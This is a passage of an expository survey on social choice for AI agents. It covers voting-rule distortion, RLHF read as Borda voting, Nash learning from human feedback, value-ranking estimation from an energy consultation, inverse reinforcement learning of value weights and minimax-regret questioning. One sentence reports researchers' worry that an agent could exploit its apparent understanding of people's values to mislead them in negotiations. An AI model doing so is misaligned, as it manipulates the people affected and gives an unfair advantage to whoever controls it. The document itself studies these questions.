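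Randomised rules have much lower distortion than deterministic ones when judged by expected welfare. One such rule picks an option uniformly at random half the time. Otherwise, it picks with probabilities proportional to a score that gives 1 for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third and so on. With m options, its distortion grows no faster than √m times log m. Later rules achieve order √m, which is the best any randomised rule can do. Leaving aside constant factors, distortion with 100 options is 10 for these rules and 10,000 for deterministic ones. A hospital might still find it hard to justify to its legal department that the department's privacy rule was rejected by a random draw.

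These are worst cases, and distortion could be lower in typical elections. *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) studies average distortion when every person's value for every option is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. It shows that for some distributions, every voting rule has an average distortion of order m, little better than choosing an option at random. But the proof uses an extreme distribution, in which every value is 0 or 1 and, on average, only one value in the whole electorate is 1. If values are instead spread evenly over an interval, even a random choice has an average distortion of at most 2. The average loss from using rankings therefore depends heavily on how people's values are distributed.

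The losses also shrink when preferences have a known structure. If people and options are points in a space and people prefer whatever is closer, a deterministic rule can always choose an option whose total distance from people is at most three times the minimum, however many options there are. Gölz and colleagues object that this assumption is restrictive. It implies that if two people strongly like one option and one of them also strongly likes a second option, the other person must like the second option too.

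Ge and colleagues study a structure closer to value preferences. Each option has a score on each of d features, each person gives each feature a weight, and a person's utility for an option is the weighted sum of its scores. If the designer knows the scores, a randomised rule can achieve distortion of order √d. The best deterministic rules achieve distortion between orders d² and d³. If the features are safety, privacy and security, d is 3 however many specifications the hospital considers. However, the model makes each option's scores sum to 1, so no specification can beat another on all three values, which sometimes happens in practice, for example when one specification is badly drafted.

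### Adding a few cardinal questions

A designer can also collect rankings and then ask each person for the numerical value of one or two options. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) showed that with a limited number of questions, deterministic rules can significantly outperform every rule that uses rankings alone, including randomised ones. One question per person reduces the distortion from order m² to order m, where m is the number of options. With a number of questions proportional to (log m)², the distortion no longer grows with m.

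*Every Bit Helps* (Ebadian and Shah, 2025) shows that with a small fixed number q of questions per person, the lowest possible distortion is of order m^(1/q) when people outnumber options. The table ignores constant factors, so only the pattern is meaningful.

| Information from each person | Growth of distortion | With 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking only, utilities sum to 1, deterministic rule | m² | 1,000,000 |
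| Ranking only, utilities sum to 1, randomised rule | √m | 32 |
| Ranking and one question | m | 1,000 |
| Ranking and two questions | √m | 32 |
| Ranking and three questions | m^(1/3) | 10 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few questions. Caragiannis and Fehrs proved that a deterministic rule needs at least on the order of log m questions per person to keep worst-case distortion below a fixed level regardless of the number of options, m. It can need far fewer to limit average distortion. For the case where every value is 0 or 1, they found a rule that keeps average distortion below a constant with one question per person.

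If there are fewer people than options, the number of people replaces m in Ebadian and Shah's formula. This helps a hospital with three parties and hundreds of possible specifications. The designer can ask each party how much its favourite is worth to it and adopt the one given the highest value. No specification can be worth more in total than the sum of the three reported values, which is at most three times the highest, so the distortion is at most 3.

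The results don't require each person's utilities to sum to 1, but they do assume that everyone answers honestly and on a common scale. A party that knew this procedure would have a strong incentive to name a large number.

### Using predicted utilities

People may also answer numerical questions inaccurately, so Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues treat such numbers as predictions that may be wrong. They measure a rule's distortion both when the prediction is correct and when it is wrong. A prediction could come from an interview or from a machine-learning model, such as one an agent has trained on its principal's past choices.

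In voting, reducing distortion when the prediction is correct increases it when the prediction is wrong. The designer can choose a setting t between 1 and m, the number of options, which gives a distortion of order t × m if the prediction is correct and m³/t if it is wrong. With ten options, a designer who trusts the prediction can set t to 1, which gives a distortion of roughly 10 if it is correct and 1,000 if it is wrong. A designer who doesn't trust it can set t to 10 and get roughly 100 in both cases, which is no improvement on plurality. No deterministic rule can achieve a better trade-off. This rule needs only a prediction of how much each person values their first choice, so an agent wouldn't have to estimate its principal's utility for every specification.

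A prediction of which option is best doesn't help at all. In the election with eleven specifications, suppose someone predicts that the compromise is best. If the rule follows the prediction and the prediction is wrong, the winner may be worth nothing. If the rule instead picks one of the favourites, it may again fall short by a factor of 50.5. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues point out that a designer can avoid this dilemma by tossing a coin between the option with the highest predicted welfare and the winner under the best rule for rankings. The expected welfare is then at least half of what either method alone would achieve.

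### Inconsistent answers carry information

The results so far assume that people always rank options in the exact order of their utilities. In practice, someone who barely cares between two options might choose either, depending on the day. The Bradley–Terry model describes this with a formula. If person i has utilities between 0 and 1, the probability that they choose x over y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u_i(x) − u_i(y))))

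The parameter β sets how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 0, people choose at random, and when β is large, they almost always choose the option they value more. At β = 4, a person who values x at 1 and y at 0 chooses x about 98 per cent of the time. If the two values differ by only 0.1, the person chooses x about 60 per cent of the time.

This inconsistency makes the vote totals reflect strength of preference. At β = 4, each of the 51 employees who barely prefer A votes for it with a probability of 52 per cent, and each of the 49 who strongly prefer B votes for A with a probability of about 2 per cent. A's expected total is only about 27 of the 100 votes, so B, the better option, will almost certainly win. For A's expected total to be a majority, β would have to be close to 200.

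Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, extended this model to full rankings and found that it reverses the classical verdict on voting rules. The Borda rule and the Copeland rule, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head majority contests, both have a distortion of at most

β(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many options there are. At β = 4, this is about 4.15. Plurality's distortion can grow exponentially with β until the number of options limits it. If the rule picks a voter at random and adopts their first choice, the distortion grows in proportion to m. Both rules look only at first places and so discard most of what the noise reveals.

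The Borda and Copeland guarantees get weaker as people become more consistent, because a slight preference then produces the same ballots as a strong one. They also depend on having enough voters for errors to average out, which takes a very large number. Three hospital departments that each submit one carefully considered ranking are too few. Their rankings may also reflect settled policy, with no randomness for a designer to exploit, and the classical bounds are then the relevant ones.

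### Language models trained on comparisons

Developers of language models have comparisons from large numbers of people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, so that differences in score predict the annotators' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Because the method fits one set of scores to all the annotators, it treats disagreement between them as if it were one person's inconsistency.

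When annotators really disagree, fitting the scores amounts to holding a vote. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out a theorem that standard reward learning ranks answers by their Borda scores. Here, an answer's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random answer from the comparison pool. At the best fit, the predicted win rate of each answer y equals its actual one:

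Borda(y) = average over z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The right-hand side increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward. Reward learning therefore favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics of Borda say this can reward blandness.

The theorem assumes that the software knows every win rate exactly and can give each answer any score. Real reward models calculate scores from shared parameters, so changing one answer's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model, unlike the Borda rule, can score one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

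Gölz and colleagues measured how much average utility these methods can lose. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2)(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. At β = 4, this is about 2.07, so for some populations, even unlimited comparisons leave users with less than half the achievable average utility.

The proof uses a small group with strong preferences and a large one with weak preferences. At β = 4, suppose about 9.4 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.05. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer, and the majority chooses against it slightly more often than not. These effects cancel out, so every answer wins half its comparisons, even though the special answer has an average utility of about 0.094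 and the others about 0.045. A method that uses only these 50–50 results can't identify the special answer, and with many answers, a guess will almost always miss it.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative method, matches this bound exactly. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average in direct comparisons, without using scores. Standard reward learning has a higher worst-case distortion, which approaches at least β, about twice the minimum, as β grows. Gölz and colleagues' upper bound for it grew with β². Alipour and Goyal's bound for Borda improves this to growth in proportion to β. At β = 10, the guaranteed maximum distortion falls from about 25 to about 10.

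Both upper limits apply only if training can change the model as much as maximising the scores requires. In practice, developers restrict how far the model may drift from its original behaviour. Under that restriction, Gölz and colleagues found cases in which the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. In these cases, most comparisons involve an answer that the original model rarely gives, so the scores are least accurate for the answers it does give. They left open whether RLHF would do better if the compared answers matched those the model usually gives.

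Developers could also ask each person for a second comparison. One comparison per person can't distinguish a population in which nobody cares from one split evenly between strong supporters and strong opponents, since both produce a tie. An egalitarian designer would treat those populations very differently. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions about the structure of utilities, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population, and a designer could then optimise for either approach. The time a person takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel, and software can record it without asking another question.

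## Estimating a person's value ranking from choices and stated reasons

Rankings and ratings of specifications show what people prefer, but not the values behind those preferences. Asking people how they rank their values is the simplest way to find out, but Murukannaiah and colleagues expected it to fail. In their 2023 framework for value inference, Liscio and colleagues similarly warned that questionnaires often lead to incomplete and hypothetical answers that don't match how people behave. Both papers cite as evidence an experiment in which students decided whether to give a mouse an electric shock.

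### The mouse experiment

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, first gave students ten hypothetical dilemmas modelled on the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves several. The students rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice the few for the many. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told them the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock after 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the situation and said what they would do.

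Thirty-four per cent of the students who read the description said they would not press the button, but only 16 per cent of those in the laboratory did not press it. Ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted what students said they would do about the imaginary mice (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no relationship). For real decisions, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1. The ratings did predict how much students in the laboratory doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

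Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted the point and replied that the study had too few participants for that test. They called the study an important but "far from conclusive" step, though they still thought that hypothetical dilemmas were of little use for predicting behaviour.

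In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a larger follow-up, 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive a real, painful shock or redirect it to a third person. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what people did. Bostyn, one of the researchers, calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Even a modest connection contradicts the 2020 agenda's unqualified claim that such answers do not predict behaviour.

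None of these experiments asked anyone to rank values, and the students with the mice had only 20 seconds to act. The evidence justifies caution about hypothetical questions about unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show that value surveys in general are futile.

The follow-up also gives a reason to be cautious about Murukannaiah and colleagues' proposed alternative of watching what people do. Every participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. According to Bostyn, a person's first decision did not predict their second. A software agent that inferred a firm principle from the first decision would often have been wrong. The participants' explanations made the switches easier to understand and showed that the same act could have different motives. Some people left the pair to be shocked because they refused to cause harm, while one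 reasoned that the two at least "have each other".

### From points to a ranking

In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) combine people's choices with the reasons they give. Someone who installs solar panels may care about sustainability, saving money, both or neither, and a written explanation can help show which. The researchers tested the idea on the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation, which had also supplied opinions for Axies.

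In April and May 2020, 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six policy options, which the organisers had developed with 45 citizens. Participants could then write a motivation for each option they had given points to, and 876 of them wrote 3,229 motivations in total. The other 500 wrote none, so an analyst can use only their points.

Four annotators identified 18 values in the motivations. Liscio and colleagues kept five that appeared at least 250 times: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (someone taking clear charge of the energy transition), cooperation, and self-determination. This kept the test manageable but left out trust, equality, and the fair distribution of benefits and burdens. A participant who cared most about fair distribution would still get a ranking of only these five values.

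A value-option matrix links the values to the policy options, with a 1 where a value is relevant to an option and a 0 where it is not. Each person can have their own matrix, but Liscio and colleagues started everyone with the same one. In it, a value is relevant to an option if at least 20 motivations from the whole survey connected the two. The table shows this matrix with the points of one imaginary participant from the paper.

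| | Municipality takes the lead | Inhabitants do it themselves | Market decides | A few large sites | Energy storage | Major energy supplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Points given** | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 | |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
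| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

A value's score is the total number of points that the participant gave to the options it is relevant to:

score(v) = Σ over options o of VO(v, o) × points(o)

The score for nature and landscape is 10 + 20 + 20 + 0 + 20 = 70. Sorting the scores gives the participant's ranking: cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership, self-determination.

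The matrix determines much of this ranking before participants allocate any points. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every option, so it scores 100 and ranks first or joint first for every participant. Cooperation is relevant to every option that leadership is relevant to, plus one more, so leadership can never rank above it. All five values are relevant to the first two options, so points given to either option raise every score equally and don't affect the ranking. On average, participants gave those two options more than half of their points.

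The cause is the threshold of 20 motivations. Annotators found leadership in 349 motivations for the municipality option and self-determination in only 35, yet the matrix has a 1 for both. A matrix that recorded how often each value came up would have kept this difference.

### Adding stated reasons

When a participant's reasons don't fit the ranking that their points produce, Liscio and colleagues give priority to the reasons. They draw on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that "valuing is deliberatively consequential". Someone who values privacy treats effects on privacy as reasons for or against acting, at least where privacy matters. If people choose by weighing their values, those values should therefore appear in the reasons they give.

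The paper compares five methods and a combination of three of them. The methods differ greatly in how they treat, for example, a second participant who gives 60 points to the municipality option, mentioning only leadership, and 40 to the inhabitants option, mentioning only self-determination.

| Method | Rule | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | Add up the points for the options each value is relevant to | All five values tie |
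| Motivations only | Count the motivations that mention each value | Leadership and self-determination tie for first, and the other three tie below them |
| Tie-breaking | Start from the choices-only ranking. If two values tie, put one that the person mentioned above one that they never mentioned | Same as motivations only |
| Motivations over choices | If a motivation mentions a value that ranks below an unmentioned one, mark the unmentioned value as irrelevant to that option and recalculate | All five values tie, because none ranks above another at the start |
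| Comparison across options | If a person justifies two options with different values, mark each value as irrelevant to the option justified by the other, and recalculate | The three unmentioned values tie for first, followed by leadership and then self-determination |
| Combined | Apply the comparison across options, then motivations over choices, then tie-breaking | Leadership, then self-determination, then the other three tied |

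The comparison across options gives the wrong result for this person when used alone. It removes leadership from the inhabitants option and self-determination from the municipality option, so leadership's score drops to 60 and self-determination's to 40. The three values the person never mentioned stay at 100. This may be why the method did slightly worse in the evaluation than using choices alone.

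The combined method then corrects the error in its motivations-over-choices step. Because the unmentioned values now rank above leadership and self-determination, this step removes them from both options and their scores fall to 0. The points still separate leadership (60) from self-determination (40), which counting motivations could not do. If the first two steps were swapped, the motivations-over-choices step would have nothing to correct and the wrong ranking would remain. Liscio and colleagues found that the order they chose gave consistently better results.

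In other cases, the combined method changes the ranking only slightly. Suppose the first participant wrote only one motivation, that they supported a few large sites to protect the landscape. The combined method would lower cost-effectiveness from 100 to 80, tying it with cooperation. Nature and landscape would stay third with 70, even though it is the only value the participant mentioned.

The method can also remove links between values and options but never add them. For example, a participant might support leaving energy to the market because it lets residents make their own decisions. The starting matrix doesn't link self-determination to the market option, so none of the points that participant gives the option would count toward self-determination. Liscio and colleagues warn that repeated rounds of consultation could remove too many links from the matrix.

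### Comparing the rankings with human judgement

Two evaluators who knew the survey read participants' points and motivations, without seeing the estimated rankings. For each pair of values, they judged which one the participant ranked higher, whether the two were equal, or whether there was too little information to tell. They made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281 of them. Both evaluators judged 269 of the remaining comparisons, and they agreed on 122 of these, or 45 per cent. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.247, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

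Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Motivations alone did almost as well as the combination. Liscio and colleagues conclude that accounting for conflicts between choices and motivations improves the estimates. The small gap between the combined method and motivations alone suggests that most of the improvement comes from using the motivations, and little from reconciling them with the choices.

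The ratio of 2.64 is hard to generalise for three reasons. The test used only pairs on which the methods disagreed, so the gap across all pairs is probably smaller. The method that used choices alone was a weak baseline, because the starting matrix fixed so much in advance. The evaluators also read the same motivations that the better methods used, so they were likely to favour those methods.

The evaluators saw the same points and the same text but disagreed about most of the pairs that both had judged. A few sentences about energy policy may not contain enough information to order five values. If so, any complete ranking would be partly guesswork, and a method that left some pairs undecided would be more accurate.

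The choice of method could also affect policy. On average, leadership ranked first when the ranking was based on motivations alone, but tied for last with self-determination when it was based on choices alone. A municipality deciding whether residents want it to take charge could draw opposite conclusions from the same survey.

Liscio and colleagues worked with a survey that had already ended, and nobody asked the participants whether their estimated rankings were right. The paper acknowledges that consulting them would have been the most effective check. It is also the only check that could reveal what people left unsaid. For example, someone may not mention cost because they take it for granted, and the method would count that omission as evidence that cost matters less to them.

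Stated reasons may also be rationalisations. A resident might support a local energy cooperative because a friend runs it, then write about the value of working together. The method and both evaluators would wrongly rank cooperation as this person's top value. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people's moral choices generally come from intuition rather than reasoning. Liscio and colleagues set this view aside because they want to support public participation, not model how individuals reach moral decisions.

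That defence works when people have to justify their demands to others. If the hospital's legal department argues for a rule on privacy grounds, the other parties can reasonably hold it to that reason, whatever its private motives. The defence is weaker for a personal agent like Charlie's, which decides when to share photographs of his surroundings. The agent needs information about what matters to him, including anything he would not write in a public survey.

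### Choosing whom to question

A conflict between someone's points and reasons can mean that the software misread the text or that the person really was inconsistent. An agent could ask the person which it was, but there may not be time to question everyone in a survey with hundreds of participants. Liscio and colleagues proposed that agents start with the people whose ranking from choices alone differs most from their ranking from motivations alone. The agent would ask each of them whether it had identified the right values in their text. It would use their answers to correct their rankings and to help train the software that reads everyone else's motivations.

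The Kemeny distance measures how much the two rankings differ. With five values there are ten pairs, and each pair adds 2 to the distance if the rankings put it in opposite orders, 1 if only one ranking ties the pair, and 0 otherwise. Two completely opposite rankings are therefore 20 apart. In the survey, the average distance between a person's two rankings was 8.

Liscio and colleagues simulated the process with the annotated survey. They hid the annotators' labels and trained RobBERT, a Dutch language model, on the motivations of 10 per cent of the participants. In each round, they selected another 39 people and revealed the labels for their motivations, as if those people had replied. They compared this with picking participants at random and with picking the motivations whose labels the model predicted with the least confidence. All three approaches came close to the best achievable performance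 once the model had been trained on about 30 per cent of the motivations, with no significant difference between them.

The distance measure may be part of the problem, because it counts missing information as conflict. If a person mentions only one value, the other four tie in their motivations-only ranking, which makes six tied pairs. If their points rank all five values without ties, the distance is at least 6, even when the value they mentioned also ranks first by points. The strategy did tend to select people who had written little, which also gave the software less text to learn from. Counting only pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders would focus the questions on real contradictions.

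Liscio and colleagues hope that the questions will also encourage participants to reflect, since someone who learns that their points and reasons don't match might reconsider one or the other. The simulation could not measure this possible benefit, and testing it would require live participants.

### Language models as readers

Even after training on all the available labels, RobBERT reached an F1 score of only 0.64, where 1 means it neither missed a value nor added a wrong one. These errors moved the final rankings by an average Kemeny distance of 1.88, slightly less than reversing one pair would. Newer language models can look for values in text by following written instructions, so a designer doesn't need to label thousands of motivations first. In one prompt, *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) asks a model which of 19 values, from a refined version of Schwartz's list, a sentence expresses.

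Language models can also record whether a text supports or opposes a value, which the energy survey's labels did not. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a judge in which GPT-4.1-mini first detects which of Schwartz's values are present, and GPT-4.1 then marks whether the text encourages acting on each one, discourages it or is neutral. With such labels, a resident who wrote that the municipality should stop worrying about the view and build turbines would no longer count as a supporter of the landscape. The judge agreed with human annotators with a kappa of about 0.62 on 240 examples. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

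In the same study, two people deciding whether a value was present in a text agreed with a kappa of 0.75, far above the 0.247 for evaluators judging which of two values mattered more to a participant. The texts and tasks differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. They still suggest that a perfect detector would leave the harder problem of ranking values unsolved, because knowing that someone mentioned both cost and landscape isn't enough to know which they would give up.

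Missed values are a particular problem for methods that treat a value's absence from someone's stated reasons as evidence that it didn't affect their choice. If the software overlooks a mention of the landscape, the combined method may conclude that the landscape played no part in the person's choice. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) notes that prompted language models still have trouble finding all the values in a sentence and controlling how confidently they assign labels, and that most detection systems still rely on smaller models trained on labelled examples.

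Longer conversations give software more evidence about a person's values than a few survey answers do. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat with an AI companion for a month, exchanging about 159 messages each on average. A language model then predicted how each person would answer a 57-question survey based on Schwartz's values. The predictions matched people's own answers moderately well, but overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. The benchmark was a questionnaire, which is the kind of evidence the 2020 agenda was meant to replace.

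Participants also examined what the system had inferred and why, which participants in the energy study could not do. They objected when it read too much into things they happened to mention, missed cultural nuances or relied on stereotypes. Even so, 13 of the 20 ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on an AI's explanations, so a participant's acceptance of an agent's account of their values does not prove that the account is accurate. The researchers also worry that an agent could use its apparent understanding to mislead people, which in a negotiation would give the party controlling the agent an unfair advantage.

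Asking people about their values through conversation may change their answers. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with a language model temporarily shifts people's value priorities towards a personal focus. If a hospital's agent chatted with nurses before asking how they rank patient safety against their own privacy, it might record a stronger preference for privacy than they would normally express. Also asking for the ranking before the conversation and again some days later would show how much of any shift lasts.

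## Learning value preferences from behaviour and well-chosen questions

Surveys and conversations depend on how people describe themselves. Software can instead infer which values would explain a person's behaviour, as Murukannaiah and colleagues proposed in 2020. It can also ask a few questions, choosing each one based on the earlier answers. Both approaches usually assume that a person has one stable set of preferences.

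### Inferring values from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, software learns to collect as much reward as it can, as measured by a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour the best choice. Preference-based reinforcement learning fits a reward function to people's comparisons between courses of action, much as RLHF does with comparisons between answers.

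Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use both techniques and separate what a value means from how much weight each agent gives it. A value's grounding is its meaning in a particular setting, expressed as a score for how well each course of action serves it. Each agent multiplies these scores by its own weights and adds them up. In their example of a driver choosing between two routes, efficiency depends on travel time and sustainability on fuel use.

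| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability but still takes the slower highway, because it saves so much fuel. An observer who assumed people always follow their top value would wrongly conclude that this driver puts sustainability first.

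The method learns groundings from experts, who judge how much better one sequence of actions serves a value than another. Behaviour alone would leave gaps, because if someone always picks the first of three options, an observer can't tell how they would rank the other two. To find an agent's weights, the software starts with a guess and calculates how an agent with those weights would behave. It then adjusts the weights until the simulated agent takes each action in each situation about as often as the real one.

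Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise weighs professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible, even at great risk). In Roadworld, agents cross part of Shanghai's road network and weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. With the correct weights, the learned groundings identified an agent's preference between two random sequences more than 98 per cent of the time in Firefighters and every time in Roadworld.

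The software also recovered the Firefighters weights almost exactly. In Roadworld, it reproduced the agents' routes perfectly but got some of the weights wrong.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Correct predictions for random pairs of routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

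Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so different weights can lead to the same routes. Whenever an agent gave two values different weights, the software got their order right, which may be enough for a designer who needs only a ranking. But software that negotiated with the learned weights in the first row would accept longer travel times for fuel savings that its principal doesn't care about. Watching the same driver where the fastest route wastes fuel would help correct the error.

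These conditions were favourable because the simulated agents maximised a weighted sum and the software had the exact probabilities of their actions, whereas a real observer would have only a sample of behaviour. The method also assumes that everyone shares one grounding for each value, which rules out a hospital whose administration and legal department mean different things by privacy. It does not allow for preferences that change with context, as Charlie's do, though Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest learning separate weights for different contexts. They have not yet tested the method on real sequences of decisions.

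### Telling preferences from mistakes

People make mistakes, so what they do isn't always what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as a reward function R, which captures what they want, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all their biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Suppose a physician always asks for consent before sharing a record. At least three explanations fit:

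| How the physician chooses | What the physician wants |
|---|---|
| Always does what best serves their wants | To ask for consent |
| Always does what worst serves their wants | To avoid asking for consent |
| Follows a fixed routine, whatever they want | Nothing in particular |

More observation can't solve this problem, because the proof assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The problem is therefore worse than the one in Roadworld, where new roads could help distinguish between the competing explanations.

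Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. For any explanation (p, R), there is an opposite one in which the person wants the reverse and plans in reverse. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. The three explanations in the table are also about as short as any explanation can be, since each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account of a physician who values privacy but is sometimes hurried or overconfident has to specify each bias and its strength, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this, but the opposite explanation is a problem either way.

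Any method therefore needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People use such assumptions all the time, which is why two colleagues can often agree that a third has made a mistake.

Most software models people as usually choosing the better option and otherwise erring at random, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. This fails when errors are systematic. For example, a physician who regularly forgets to ask for consent at the end of a long shift would appear to value consent less than they do. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when a person acts on a slightly distorted version of their true reward function, no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias.

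Economists face a similar problem when they infer preferences from a series of choices. With S situations and A actions in each, the choice probabilities provide only S × (A − 1) independent numbers, too few to determine all S × A rewards. Analysts therefore add assumptions, such as a fixed reward for one action in every situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model with wrong assumptions can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when conditions change. However, some predictions hold whichever reward function is correct.

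Researchers can also study how people err by watching them pursue known goals. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training software on tasks with known rewards, so that it learns to infer goals from behaviour. A hospital could run exercises in which trainers tell physicians exactly what to aim for, though physicians might make different mistakes on a real ward. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider people who perform poorly at first and improve with practice. They prove that some algorithms can learn such a person's preferences and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

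The 2020 agenda proposed that agents learn from approval and sanctions. These add evidence, but interpreting them also requires assumptions, because a principal may approve out of politeness or inattention. Interpreting answers to questions requires assuming that people answer sincerely and know which option they prefer, but this assumption is at least easy to state.

### Asking only what the decision needs

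A designer choosing a specification may not need to know a stakeholder's exact weights. Suppose a stakeholder gives safety a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and privacy a weight of 1 − w. Specification A serves only safety and scores w, B serves only privacy and scores 1 − w, and C serves both moderately well and scores 0.6 whatever w is.

The regret of a choice is how much worse it is than the best available option. The designer doesn't know w, so the minimax regret criterion looks at the worst case for each specification and picks the one whose worst case is mildest:

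min over x of max over y and w of [u(y; w) − u(x; w)]

Here x is the specification the designer adopts, y is any alternative, u is the stakeholder's utility, and w ranges over every weight that fits the answers so far. At first, w could be anything. A's maximum regret is 1, because B would score 1 and A would score 0 if the stakeholder cared only about privacy. B's maximum regret is also 1, for the opposite reason. C's maximum regret is 0.4, so it is the best choice if the designer can't ask any questions.

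Now suppose the stakeholder says they prefer C to A. Then w is at most 0.6. If they also prefer C to B, then 1 − w is at most 0.6, so w is at least 0.4.

| Answers so far | Possible values of w | Maximum regret of A | Maximum regret of B | Maximum regret of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C over A | 0 to 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C over A, C over B | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

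Two answers prove that C is best without revealing w, so the designer still doesn't know whether this stakeholder puts safety or privacy first. If the stakeholder had preferred A to C, one answer would have proved A best.

The middle row shows a drawback of stopping after the first answer, since the second answer reverses the recommendation. The criterion initially recommends B because a stakeholder who cares only about privacy would lose 0.4 under C, while nobody with a w of 0.6 or less would lose more than 0.2 under B.

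With many specifications, the software needs a way to choose its questions. One strategy is to compare the current recommendation with the alternative that could outperform it by the most, then ask about the differences between them. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes this approach and suggests stopping when that margin, the maximum regret, is acceptable or further questions are too burdensome. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), a similar strategy found near-optimal behaviour in randomly generated decision problems after fewer than 50 questions, less than one per unknown number. Much of the reward function was still uncertain, and it took more questions to prove that the behaviour was near-optimal.

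A related criterion, maximin utility, picks the specification with the highest guaranteed score. In the example, it would pick C at every stage, because C guarantees 0.6 while B guarantees only 0.4 after the first answer. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) compared questions designed for each criterion on synthetic data. Each set of questions did better on the criterion it was designed for, but the regret-based questions took more computation.

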